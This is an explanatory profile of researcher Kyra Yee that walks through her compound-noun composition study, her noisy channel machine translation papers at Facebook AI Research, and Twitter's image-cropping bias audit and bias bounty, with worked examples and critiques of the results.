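# Kyra Yee: from machine translation research to Twitter's machine learning ethics team

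## Who is Kyra Yee, and how did her research begin?

Kyra Yee is a machine learning researcher who has published on machine translation and on bias in social media algorithms. She did her most prominent work at Twitter, on the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta). She was a joint first author of the team's 2021 audit of Twitter's image-cropping software and the lead author of a study of bias in the company's detection of abusive tweets.

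Her first paper, on the meaning of compound nouns, appeared in 2016 and lists her affiliation as Pomona College in Claremont, California. By 2019 she was publishing on machine translation with Facebook AI Research (FAIR); her author page, *Kyra Yee*, in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists two such papers from that year. By 21 September 2020 she was a research engineer on Twitter's META team, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), a feature on Twitter's cropping algorithm. The cropping audit, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), lists Twitter as the affiliation of all three. The META team ended in November 2022, when Twitter laid off most of its members soon after Elon Musk bought the company. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI evaluation from May 2025, lists Yee among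 its twenty authors, with the job-search company Indeed as her affiliation.

Most of these dates come from paper bylines and press interviews, which show that she held a post at a given time but not when she started or left. Bylines can also be out of date by the time a paper appears. A page on one of her co-authors, Meta AI's *Michael Auli*, dates her last translation paper to 18 November 2020, but Tech Brew places her at Twitter two months earlier.

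Less is on record about her education. Her first paper and the programme of the seminar where she presented it both name Pomona College, but neither gives her degree, subject or year. No public biography, speaker's page or college page appears to give these details either.

### A summer project on compound nouns

Yee did the research for that first paper in the summer of 2016, away from her own college, in a ten-week undergraduate research programme at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs. The US National Science Foundation funded the programme. According to the preface of the university's *Proceedings of the Seminar Machine Learning* (2016), the students chose their own projects, wrote proposals, designed and coded algorithms, and then wrote papers. Jugal Kalita, a professor at the university, edited the volume and was Yee's co-author. Yee presented the work on 5 August 2016, and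 in December it appeared in the proceedings of a natural language processing conference in Varanasi, India.

The subject was a gap in a technique that was then standard. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program computes it from the company the word keeps in a large body of text, so that words which turn up in similar surroundings get similar lists. "Bomb" and "grenade" should end up close together, "bomb" and "teapot" far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

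cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "bomb" were (4, 1) and "squad" were (2, 3), their cosine similarity would be 11 divided by about 14.9, or about 0.74. The vectors in Yee's main experiment had 500 numbers each.

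This works well for single words but badly for a phrase like "bomb squad chief", which is so rare that even a very large collection of text contains too few examples to compute a vector from. The alternative is to build the phrase's vector from the vectors for "bomb", "squad" and "chief", and in 2016 researchers disagreed about which formula did this best. Yee and Kalita compared several formulas in *Composition of Compound Nouns Using Distributional Semantics* (2016). Earlier comparisons had mostly been limited to two-word phrases and to English. Yee and Kalita included phrases of up to four words and added Spanish, in which, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to compose word vectors before.

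Compound nouns are a hard case because English grammar shows little about how their parts relate. A meeting room is a room for meetings, salt water is water with salt dissolved in it, and an aircraft engine is a part of an aircraft, yet all three have the same form. With three words, the reader must also work out which two belong together. A computer science department is a department of computer science, not a science department that has something to do with computers. Spanish puts a preposition between the nouns, but it is nearly always "de", which covers almost any relation. *Zapatos de piel* are shoes made of leather, while *zapatos de invierno* are shoes to wear in winter. Yee and Kalita therefore dropped the preposition and combined only the nouns.

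### Adding and multiplying meanings

The two simplest formulas add or multiply the vectors number by number. With the values above, addition gives "bomb squad" the vector (4 + 2, 1 + 3) = (6, 4), and multiplication gives it (4 × 2, 1 × 3) = (8, 3). If "chief" is (0, 5), addition gives "bomb squad chief" the vector (6, 9), and multiplication gives it (0, 15). Multiplying by zero removes the information about bombs and squads in the first number. Under multiplication, every compound in this example that combines positive vectors with "chief" would point in the same direction, so cosine similarity could not distinguish them. Real word vectors seldom contain exact zeros, but they contain many small numbers, and multiplying several of those together has a similar effect.

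Both formulas also ignore word order, so "blood donor" and "donor blood" come out identical. The tensor product preserves order by multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second, but the result is much larger. Two vectors of 500 numbers produce 250,000 numbers, and a third word brings the total to 125 million. Weighted addition, αu + βv, can distinguish the two orders without enlarging the vector, because the weights α and β let one noun count for more than the other. Yee and Kalita also tried a combined formula, αu + βv + γuv, which mixes weighted addition with multiplication. This work predates large language models, which derive a representation of a phrase from the whole text around it and need no separate formula for joining fixed word vectors.

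### The comparison with human judgments

Yee and Kalita needed compounds that people had rated for similarity to find out which formula came closest to human intuition. No such data existed for Spanish or for longer phrases, so they made their own. They computed English word vectors from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, and Spanish ones from a copy of Spanish Wikipedia. Then they drew 150 test compounds at random from lists of common ones, with 25 each of two, three and four nouns in each language. For every noun in a test compound, they picked a two-noun compound that shared it. For example, they compared "bomb squad chief" with "bomb damage", "drug squad" and "police chief".

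Unpaid volunteers, seven for English and four for Spanish, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 in an online survey. Yee and Kalita averaged the ratings and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare them with the cosine similarities that each formula produced. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| | English, 2 nouns | English, 3 | English, 4 | Spanish, 2 | Spanish, 3 | Spanish, 4 |
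|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.617 | 0.331 | 0.650 | 0.365 | 0.585 | 0.230 |
| Multiplication | 0.624 | -0.057 | 0.372 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.105 |
| Tensor product | 0.621 | -0.041 | 0.321 | 0.357 | 0.040 | 0.266 |
| Weighted addition | 0.633 | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.371 | 0.690 | 0.435 |
| Combined formula | 0.670 | 0.338 | 0.658 | 0.342 | 0.652 | 0.434 |
| Agreement among raters | 0.441 | 0.347 | 0.321 | 0.341 | 0.357 | 0.170 |

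Addition and multiplication performed about equally well on two-noun English compounds. On three-noun compounds, the correlation with human judgment fell from 0.617 to 0.331 for addition and from 0.624 to -0.057, or almost no correlation, for multiplication. Yee and Kalita attributed multiplication's drop to the problem of zeros and small numbers, which gets worse with each added word, and called the result strong evidence against using multiplication for longer phrases.

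The full set of figures supports a narrower claim, that multiplication scores below addition on all four sets of longer compounds, in both languages. Length alone cannot explain the drop in English scores at three nouns, because scores rise again at four, where addition does better than it did at two. With only 25 compounds in each set, the three-noun English set may just have been difficult. Yee and Kalita slightly overstate their results when they write that every way of combining the nouns beat using one noun alone. For two-noun Spanish compounds, the main noun alone scored 0.280 and multiplication scored 0.258. They also do not explain how they took a cosine between the tensor product of a three-noun compound and that of a two-noun one, which are lists of very different lengths.

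The small number of raters is a more serious weakness. Yee and Kalita measured agreement by comparing each volunteer's ratings with those of the others, and the correlation for four-noun Spanish compounds was only 0.170. Each language had 225 pairs, and the volunteers saw every pair in both orders to even out any effect of sequence, which makes 450 ratings in a survey that took about fifteen minutes. The paper does not make clear whether people spent two seconds on each answer or divided the pairs among themselves, which would mean that some averages rest on even fewer opinions. In the August version, published in the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs proceedings, Yee and Kalita reported the same results and said that the study needed more participants, especially for Spanish. The December version leaves that remark out.

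The scores for weighted addition and the combined formula should be treated with extra caution. Yee and Kalita tried many weights, kept those whose results correlated best with the volunteers' ratings, and then scored the formulas against the same ratings. A formula with adjustable weights will nearly always look good on such a test, because the weights can fit chance patterns in the data. The usual safeguard is to set the weights on one group of compounds and test them on another.

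The gains fit this worry, since the biggest ones came where the ratings were least reliable. In English, which had more raters, weighted addition improved on plain addition by at most 0.016. In Spanish, it raised the score from 0.585 to 0.690 on three nouns and from 0.230 to 0.435 on four. The search for weights also seems to have been incomplete. The combined formula becomes weighted addition when γ is zero, so it should score at least as well after a thorough search, but it scores lower on all three Spanish sets.

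Based on these weights, Yee and Kalita suggest that as a compound grows, its main noun matters less to the meaning and the nouns that modify it matter more. But when they forced the two weights to add up to one, the best modifier weight in English was 0.9 for three-noun compounds and 0.1 for four-noun compounds. They attributed this drop to quirks of a small data set, which could also explain the trend they suggest.

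### Classifying the relation between two nouns

Similarity ratings have a poor reputation as a test of word vectors. In the paper that opens the same seminar volume, David Foley and Kalita call such tasks "fairly subjective" and note that success on them does not predict success on practical ones. Yee and Kalita added the practical task of classifying two-noun English compounds by the relation between the nouns, such as part and whole or material and object. They used a large data set that other researchers had already labelled with 37 relations. After they removed compounds containing words missing from their vocabularies, 18,669 were left. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between categories, on 80 per cent of these and kept the rest for testing.

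Earlier systems of this kind had given the classifier the vectors of the two nouns side by side. Yee and Kalita also gave it the composed vector. With the nouns alone, the classifier was right on 77.3 per cent of the unseen compounds. Including a vector composed by multiplication raised accuracy to 78.23 per cent, while including one composed by addition lowered it to 76.95 per cent. Multiplication, which had failed on long phrases, was the most useful formula here. A likely reason, which the paper does not discuss, is that a classifier can easily work out the sum from the two vectors it already has, whereas the product records how the two nouns interact.

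The gain is small, about 35 more correct answers in a test set of some 3,700, and Yee and Kalita report no test of statistical significance. It also depends on the word vectors used. The best results came from joining four different collections, and with one of them, word2vec, on its own, the multiplied vector lowered accuracy on unseen compounds from 76.67 to 76.04 per cent. But the gain was larger, 2.02 percentage points, when they repeatedly split the training data and tested on the part held back, so the improvement is probably real but modest. It was enough to put the system just ahead of a neural network that Corina Dima and Erhard Hinrichs had published the year before, with 77.12 per cent on unseen compounds. This result is the more reliable of the paper's two because it is based on thousands of labelled examples instead of a handful of volunteers.

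## What did she work on at Facebook AI Research?

At Facebook AI Research, Yee worked on a way to improve machine translation by checking how well each candidate translation accounts for the original sentence. She was first author of a 2019 paper on the method. She also co-wrote a paper on Facebook's entry in a translation competition that year and a 2020 paper on making the method faster. Michael Auli, a research scientist at the laboratory, co-wrote all three.

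The only mention of her post there is a footnote in Bhosale, Yee and colleagues' *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020), which says she did the work during a "Facebook AI Residency". The paper gives her affiliation by then as Twitter Cortex, a machine learning group at Twitter. The residency was a full-time, one-year training post that paired residents with Facebook's researchers and engineers, according to Meta Research's *Q&A with Facebook AI residents Tatiana Likhomanenko and Siddharth Karamcheti* (2019). None of the bylines or footnotes gives dates for hers, but the earliest paper to list her at Facebook is from July 2019. A one-year residency that included that month would have ended by July 2020, which fits Tech Brew's account placing her at Twitter by September 2020.

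### Scoring a translation in reverse

By 2019 the usual translation system was a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that takes in a sentence and produces its translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network estimates p(y|x), the probability of a translation y given the source sentence x. Yee, Ng and colleagues call it the direct model in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

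A direct model learns from pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce for many languages. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Swahili and English, where translations are rare but English text is abundant. A direct model also chooses each token partly based on the tokens before it, so after a very predictable opening it may continue fluently with little influence from the source sentence. Researchers call this "explaining away".

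Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, gives another way to compute the same quantity:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The first term, p(x|y), is the channel model, which gives the probability of the source sentence given the translation. The second, p(y), is the language model, which gives the probability of the translation as a sentence in its own language. The system ignores the denominator, p(x), because it is the same for every candidate translation. The name comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a receiver reconstructs a message that has passed through a noisy channel. Here the German sentence is treated as a garbled English one. Warren Weaver suggested treating translation this way when information theory was new, and the approach dominated the field for decades from the 1990s, according to *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural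 Networks* (2018).

Yee and her co-authors used an ordinary translation network, trained in the opposite direction, as the channel model. To translate from German to English, they gave an English-to-German network a candidate English translation and computed how likely it would be to produce the original German sentence. This network needs translated pairs for training, but the language model can train on any ordinary text because it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Yee and her colleagues trained their English language model on 193 million sentences of news and their German one on 260 million.

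### The combined score

When the system builds a translation token by token, it ranks the candidates by this score:

(1/t) log p(y|x) + (λ/s) (log p(x|y) + log p(y))

Here x is the source sentence, s is its length in tokens, y is the translation so far and t is the length of y. The weight λ sets how much the channel and language models count relative to the direct model, and the researchers chose it by trying values on a separate set of sentences. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. Dividing by t and s keeps the two halves balanced as the translation grows.

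Under Bayes' rule alone, the other two terms in this formula would replace the direct model. Yee and colleagues kept it because the system had to run it anyway to produce a shortlist of candidates.

The following example shows how the score can detect an omission. The source, *Der Arzt kam gestern zu spät* ("The doctor came late yesterday"), has six words, and one of the two candidate translations leaves out "yesterday". The numbers are invented, each word counts as one token, and λ is 1.

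| Logarithm of the probability | "The doctor came late yesterday" | "The doctor came late" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | -3 | -2 |
| Channel model | -6 | -15 |
| Language model | -15 | -12 |
| Combined score | -3/5 + (-6 - 15)/6 = -4.1 | -2/4 + (-15 - 12)/6 = -5.0 |

The direct model and the language model both score the shorter sentence higher, and it is good English. Without the channel model, its total would be -2.5, against -3.1 for the complete translation. But nothing in "The doctor came late" makes the word *gestern* likely, so the channel model gives the German sentence a far lower probability given the shorter translation, and the complete translation ends up with the higher total.

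### Using the whole source sentence

Yu and colleagues, at Oxford and DeepMind, had already revived the noisy channel for neural networks, but they had avoided using an ordinary translation network as the channel model because such a network needs its whole input before it starts. During translation, the channel model's input is the unfinished translation. They instead built a network that moves through both sentences in small steps. At each step it either takes in one more token of the translation or predicts the next token of the source. Partway through a translation, it has therefore predicted only part of the source.

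Yee and colleagues trained an ordinary network on complete sentences, then gave it partial translations and had it score the entire source each time. Scoring the entire source matters most when word order differs between the languages. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause where English needs it near the start, so a score based on only the first few German words would miss that verb.

A network trained on complete sentences might do badly with fragments. To test this, they trained a second channel model on every opening of each translation. The second model was slightly better at predicting the source from short openings, but this advantage disappeared after 15 tokens, and the ordinary network was much better with complete translations.

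Running the channel model on every possible next token would have been far too slow. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and five partial translations in play, it would mean 160,000 runs for each token of output. Like Yu and colleagues, they used a two-step beam search, a procedure that keeps only a few of the best partial translations at any time:

1. The direct model takes each of the five partial translations and proposes its ten most likely next tokens, which gives 50 candidates.
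2. The channel model and language model score all 50, and the system keeps the five with the best combined scores.

It repeats these steps until the translation is finished. For each token, the channel model still has to run 50 times, covering the full source sentence each time, while the direct model runs five times.

Reranking is a simpler method in which the direct model first produces a list of complete translations, and the other two models then score each one. This covers fewer possibilities than a search at every token, but the channel model always has a whole translation to score. Yee and colleagues found that the channel model benefits from this much more than the alternatives do, and they got their best results with reranking. When reranking, they dropped the division by length, because complete candidates are roughly equally long, and gave the channel and language models separate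 weights.

### How much it helped

They measured quality with BLEU, then the standard automatic score for translation. BLEU compares a system's output with a human translation of the same text:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B, the penalty for short output, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the human version and e^(1 - r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the human version and c is the length of the output. A score of 100 means the two texts are identical. Good translations score much lower, because there are many correct ways to word a sentence.

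The table gives the results on news text for reranking lists of 50 candidates. An ensemble combines the predictions of two direct models. A right-to-left model writes its translation from the last word to the first, and competition entries often used one for reranking.

| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 34.5 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| Ensemble | 35.5 | 29.0 | 25.2 |
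| Direct and language models | 36.0 | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| Direct, right-to-left and language models | 36.8 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| Direct and channel models | 35.1 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| Direct, channel and language models | 37.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

Yee and colleagues report in their abstract that the full method beat the direct model by 3.2 points on German to English. That comparison favors the full method, because the direct model had no access to the extra 193 million English sentences. The full method beat the right-to-left system, which used the same language model, by 0.9 points.

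The channel model helped little without the language model. It reached 35.1, below the ensemble, and on English to German it fell just short of the direct model alone. On German to English, the channel model alone added 0.6 points and the language model alone added 1.5, but together they added 3.2, more than the sum of their separate gains. This supports the paper's main argument that a language model is safer to rely on when something else ties the translation to the source.

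On Chinese to English, the full method beat the right-to-left system by only 0.2. Yee and colleagues trained each system three times from different random starting points, and the full method's scores varied by about that much between runs, so this result is weak evidence that the full method is better. The German-to-English lead was much larger than that variation. They also chose their weights using news from 2016 and reported these results on news from 2017, a safeguard that Yee's study of compound nouns had lacked.

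The list of authors differs between versions. The preprint names Yee, Nathan Ng, Yann Dauphin and Auli, with a note that Dauphin, by then at Google Brain, had done the work at Facebook. The November 2019 conference version, listed in the ACL Anthology as Yee, Dauphin and Auli (2019), leaves out Ng, as does Meta's page for the paper, and neither listing gives a reason.

### The 2019 competition

Ng, a software engineer at Facebook, led the paper on the company's entry in the news translation task at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Yee was second author, and the others were Auli, Alexei Baevski, Myle Ott and Sergey Edunov, a research engineering manager. *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng, Yee and colleagues, 2019) describes systems that translate English to and from German and Russian. The team had built a strong translator for each direction, so they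 could use each one as the channel model for the opposite direction.

On English to German, the new system scored 50.6 BLEU on the previous year's test, 4.5 points above Facebook's 2018 entry. Reranking, the last of several improvements, added about 1.4 of those points. The rest came from larger networks, cleaner data, further training on news, ensembles and back-translation, in which a reverse translator turns untranslated text into artificial sentence pairs. Across the four translation directions, reranking added about 1 to 1.5 points, even though the systems had already learned from large amounts of untranslated text through back-translation.

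Human judges ranked Facebook first in all four directions. Facebook AI (2019) announced that the organisers had declared its English-to-German translations "superhuman", meaning that judges preferred them to human experts' translations. Facebook came first only after the organisers adjusted the ratings for how harshly each judge marked. Before the adjustment, Facebook's system and the human translators had the same average, 90.3 out of 100, and a Microsoft system had 93.0. When judges rated whole documents instead of sentences, Facebook's German-to-English system was second among entries that used only the data supplied.

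### Making the method faster

Reranking was practical, but running the channel model during the search was still slow. Shruti Bhosale led the 2020 paper on this problem, with Yee, Edunov and Auli. They made three changes:

- **A smaller channel model.** They replaced a network of 283 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, with one of 24 million.
- **A smaller vocabulary.** The channel model only has to score a source sentence that the system already has. They computed probabilities for the tokens in the current batch of source sentences plus the 500 most common ones, about 1,050 in all instead of 28,048.
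- **Fewer candidates.** The direct model proposed three next tokens for each partial translation instead of ten.

The times below are for translating one German-to-English test set on a single graphics processor, and the BLEU scores are averages over four others.

| | BLEU | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One direct model | 38.8 | 20 |
| Three direct models | 39.5 | 59 |
| Three direct models and a language model | 40.3 | 84 |
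| 2019 noisy channel method | 40.5 | 550 |
| Fast version, 24-million-parameter channel model | 40.5 | 92 |
| Fast version, 2.7-million-parameter channel model | 40.2 | 56 |

The fast version matched the old score in 92 seconds instead of 550, about six times faster. The real gain may have been larger, because the 550-second run probably already used only three candidates. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhosale and colleagues report that the large channel model took 1,656 seconds with the 2019 settings of ten candidates and the full vocabulary, about eighteen times as long as the fast version.

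The smallest channel model translated very poorly on its own, with a BLEU score of 10, yet it was nearly as useful as the large one for checking translations. Bhosale and colleagues took this as support for their view that the channel model mainly serves to reject output unrelated to the source, which is much easier than translating. The advantage over ordinary ensembles was modest, however. Three direct models with the same language model came within 0.2 points of the fast version and took slightly less time. The strongest system combined the two approaches and reached 41.0 BLEU in 131 seconds.

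They also tested Romanian to English, for which they had only 612,000 translated pairs, and set a new record of 40.4 BLEU. The previous best was 39.9, by mBART, a network that first learns to repair damaged text and then trains on translations. The slow method set the record while keeping 50 partial translations at a time. It took 12,554 seconds, compared with 93 for mBART. The fast version scored 40.3 in 631 seconds. With the usual five partial translations, the fast version roughly matched mBART in speed and quality.

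### Reranking since then

Facebook kept using noisy channel reranking after Yee left. *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (Tran, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used it as the last stage and ranked first in ten translation directions on automatic scores.

Leading translation systems now use large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entrants in the 2025 WMT competition built on them, and that the best system overall was Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reranking is still used, in a different form. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, each translate every text eight times, trying to improve on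 the last attempt each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash also compared the versions in pairs, and the one with the best win-loss record went forward. This design has no separate channel model. Omissions remain a problem. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, found missing or added content in 21.2 per cent of its previous translation model's output, and reports cutting that share by 74 per cent in the new one.

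## What was her part in Twitter's image-cropping audit and bias bounty?

For the 2021 audit, Yee and two colleagues measured racial and gender gaps in how Twitter cropped photographs. She then helped run a public contest, called a bias bounty, in which outsiders looked for further harms in the same software.

Her team, META, was part of Twitter Cortex, according to an undated Twitter job advertisement titled *Director, ML Ethics Transparency and Accountability (META)*. Yee's last translation paper also lists a Cortex affiliation. The advertisement describes a team that combined machine learning with social science, policy, law and user research. Luca Belli co-founded META and led its research, according to his profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

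Sources disagree about when the team began. TWIML's podcast page *Productizing ML at Scale at Twitter with Yi Zhuang* (June 2019) mentions a "newly assembled 'Meta' team" working on bias, fairness and accountability, but Gizmodo (2022) says the team formed in 2021. The earlier date has better support. Yee was already on the team in September 2020, and Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) reports that the team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, and its product lead, Jutta Williams, joined while the audit was under way. According to the same article, Chowdhury came in early 2021, when Twitter hired the team from her start-up, Parity AI. That April, Twitter announced that META would lead its work on responsible machine learning. Gizmodo may have mistaken this expansion for the team's founding.

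No published interview gives Yee's reasons for moving from translation to ethics. The cropping system was new to her. She told Tech Brew that her reaction was "What the heck is saliency?" when complaints about the system spread in September 2020.

### How Twitter cropped photographs

Saliency is the extent to which people's eyes go to a given part of an image. In 2018 Twitter began using a model that predicted it, so that photographs in the timeline would have consistent sizes and people could see more tweets at a glance. The model had learned from eye-tracking data, which records where people look when researchers show them pictures. For each new photograph, the software worked as follows:

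1. The model divided the image into a grid and gave every point a saliency score.
2. The software took the point with the highest score as the focal point.
3. It trimmed either the height or the width to the required shape, keeping the focal point inside the crop and as near the centre as possible.

The cropping system repeated the last step for each preview shape that different devices needed. If the scores were nearly the same on the left and right, it cropped to the centre. People tended to score highly, but so did text, objects and high-contrast backgrounds.

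The complaints began on 18 September 2020 with Colin Madland, a white PhD student. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Madland had posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland. Other users then ran their own tests. One placed Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell far apart in the same image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever of them was on top, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). Users also complained about crops that showed women's bodies instead of their heads. An earlier preview of a VentureBeat article had cut off the heads of both women in a picture of two women and two men.

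Twitter had tested the system for bias before launch and found none. It described the test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). For each pair of groups, such as white and Black people or men and women, staff combined two faces into one image 200 times and recorded which face contained the highest score. Shen and colleagues blame the failure on users interacting with the system in ways Twitter had not anticipated. The test was also too small to reliably detect the 4-point racial gap that Yee and her co-authors later found, because with 200 trials, chance alone can move the result about 7 percentage points either way from an even split. Size explains less well why the test missed the 8-point gap between women and men.

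### What the audit measured

Yee worked on the audit with Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, also of META, and Shubhanshu Mishra, from a Twitter research team that worked on understanding the content of tweets. They state that they contributed equally but don't say who did which part.

They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's gender and ethnic group. They converted the ethnic groups into US census categories and compared four sets: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. In each trial they drew one photograph at random from each of two sets, joined them side by side and ran the model to see which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of sets.

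Their standard was demographic parity, which here means that the model should choose each group about equally often. Yee and colleagues say that the model lacks parity for group a, compared with group b, if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 - ε

R = 1 means that the focal point falls on the person, and A is that person's group. The top of the fraction is therefore the probability that the model chooses the person from group a, and the bottom is the same probability for group b. The tolerance ε sets how large a gap counts as unequal. If the model chose group a in 46 of 100 trials and group b in 54, the ratio would be about 0.85, which fails the test at a tolerance of 0.1 but passes at 0.2. Yee and colleagues did not fix a tolerance and instead reported whether each gap was bigger than chance would produce.

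The table gives the main results. The first four come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which reports them as differences from 50 per cent. The last comes from the paper.

| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
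| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

With 10,000 trials per pairing, the margin of error is about one point, so even the smallest gap is real for this set of photographs. The figures are less certain for photographs in general because the trials reused the same pictures, with each photograph of a white woman appearing about 47 times in every pairing.

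In a further test, Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the highest scores. The model still favored women, but it favored white women over Black women by less, and among men it now favored Black men. A face's score depended partly on what was beside it. They suggest that contrast caused the racial gap, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. A Twitter user who had tested 92 pairs of faces on plain white backgrounds found a preference for Black faces, which fits this explanation. Contrast might explain the gender gap too, since women's faces vary more in brightness than men's, perhaps because of make-up. Yee and colleagues call these explanations speculative and add that contrast would not excuse the gaps. They did not examine whether the eye-tracking data was biased.

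To test the complaint about women's bodies, they used 100 photographs of each gender that were tall enough to be likely to show the body and had more than one high-scoring area. No more than three crops per gender missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports jersey. A smaller set of pictures showing bare skin gave similar results. They found no sign that the model singled out women's bodies, but called the analysis preliminary. Three misses in 100 are consistent with a true rate as high as about 8 per cent, and photographs of celebrities may differ from those people post on Twitter.

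### How a small difference becomes a large one

Yee and colleagues also objected to the software always taking the highest score, an operation called argmax. They named the resulting distortion "argmax bias".

Suppose a photograph shows two colleagues, Ana and Ben, whose highest scores are 0.51 and 0.49. If 1,000 people post the photograph, the software crops to Ana every time, and Ben appears in none of the previews, even though their scores differ by only 0.02. If the software instead chose between them at random in proportion to their scores, Ana would appear in about 510 previews and Ben in about 490.

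Sharing makes the problem worse, because a small number of pictures reach most of the audience. If one of them marks something Ana and Ben did together but the crop shows only Ana, the public may come to associate it with her alone. The paper's example is a VentureBeat picture of AI researchers, probably the one behind the earlier complaint about women's heads. The top and bottom halves had almost the same scores, but the crop showed the bottom half. Using the point with the second-highest score would have moved the crop to the top.

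Yee and her co-authors did not measure how much argmax bias affected what people saw on Twitter, and left that for later work. The obvious fixes have drawbacks. Choosing a point at random could crop the same photograph differently each time, and averaging the best points could centre the crop on the empty space between two people.

### Why equal numbers were not enough

The audit's main conclusion was that Twitter should stop cropping by saliency even if it could close every gap in the table. Yee and her colleagues were concerned with representational harm, which occurs when a depiction reinforces a group's subordination, for example by stereotyping its members or leaving them out. Demographic parity measures how often a group appears, but the harm also depends on what the picture means. If a photograph shows a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person, cropping to one of them means something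 different if they are software engineers than if they are criminals. Choosing each group exactly half the time would not account for that difference.

They made a similar argument about women's bodies. People who see a photo cropped to a woman's torso do not know that the software picked that area because of a jersey number, and they interpret the crop in light of a long history of treating women as sexual objects. The low error rate therefore did not resolve the complaint.

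They objected more broadly to the assumption that every photograph has a best crop, which a model can predict from where people look. The person posting the photograph may want to emphasise something else. They considered letting users choose from several high-scoring points, letting users set the focal point, or showing the whole image. The first two require effort from users, and the third makes very long or wide pictures hard to read. They preferred showing the original image where possible, and recommended further studies with users, especially those from marginalised groups, to resolve the remaining questions.

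In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, with a preview for the person posting. It cropped photographs of other shapes to the centre, Chowdhury told Tech Brew. Twitter had promised on 1 October 2020, before the audit was finished, to rely less on automatic cropping, and it had started testing the new display in March 2021. The audit therefore gave evidence and reasons for a change already under way, though Gizmodo presents the change as a result of META's findings. A Twitter spokesperson later told Tech Brew that retiring the algorithm was still "a work in progress".

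Yee thought the paper was good but "pretty limited in scope", and told Tech Brew that its discussion of race was "very overly simplified to Black and white". A footnote supports her criticism. In a small test, the model chose Asian people over Black people 62 per cent of the time and over white people 60 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points. Both gaps are larger than the overall gap between white and Black people, but the authors left them out of the main results because they had too few photographs of Asian people.

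### The bias bounty

Yee hoped for a formal way for the public to report problems that META had not thought of, and the bias bounty provided one for a week. It adapted a practice from computer security, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their software. Chowdhury had thought of the idea three years earlier at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and the team had about four weeks to prepare a contest for the 2021 event. Twitter released the model and the cropping code again and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August (Twitter, 2021). The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500.

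Yee was among the META staff who worked out how to score the entries. She told Tech Brew that people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair, whereas a security flaw either lets someone break in or does not. The team consulted Twitter's legal and risk departments and the contest's four judges on the scoring rules. Entrants earned points for explaining clearly how a bias would hurt a community, for covering more than one marginalised group, and for the number of people affected. About 32 entries arrived, most in the last few hours. Yee helped grade them over a weekend before the judges chose the winners.

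Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize by testing how changes to a face's features affected the model's scores. The table lists the winning findings, mostly from Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age language and skin tone issues*, a repost of a ZDNet article.

| Award | Finding |
|---|---|
| First | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
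| Second | In pictures of several people, it almost never chose someone with white hair |
| Third | It treated memes in English and in Arabic script differently, and was more likely to show the English text |
| Most innovative | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | Adding padding around an image could prevent the crop |

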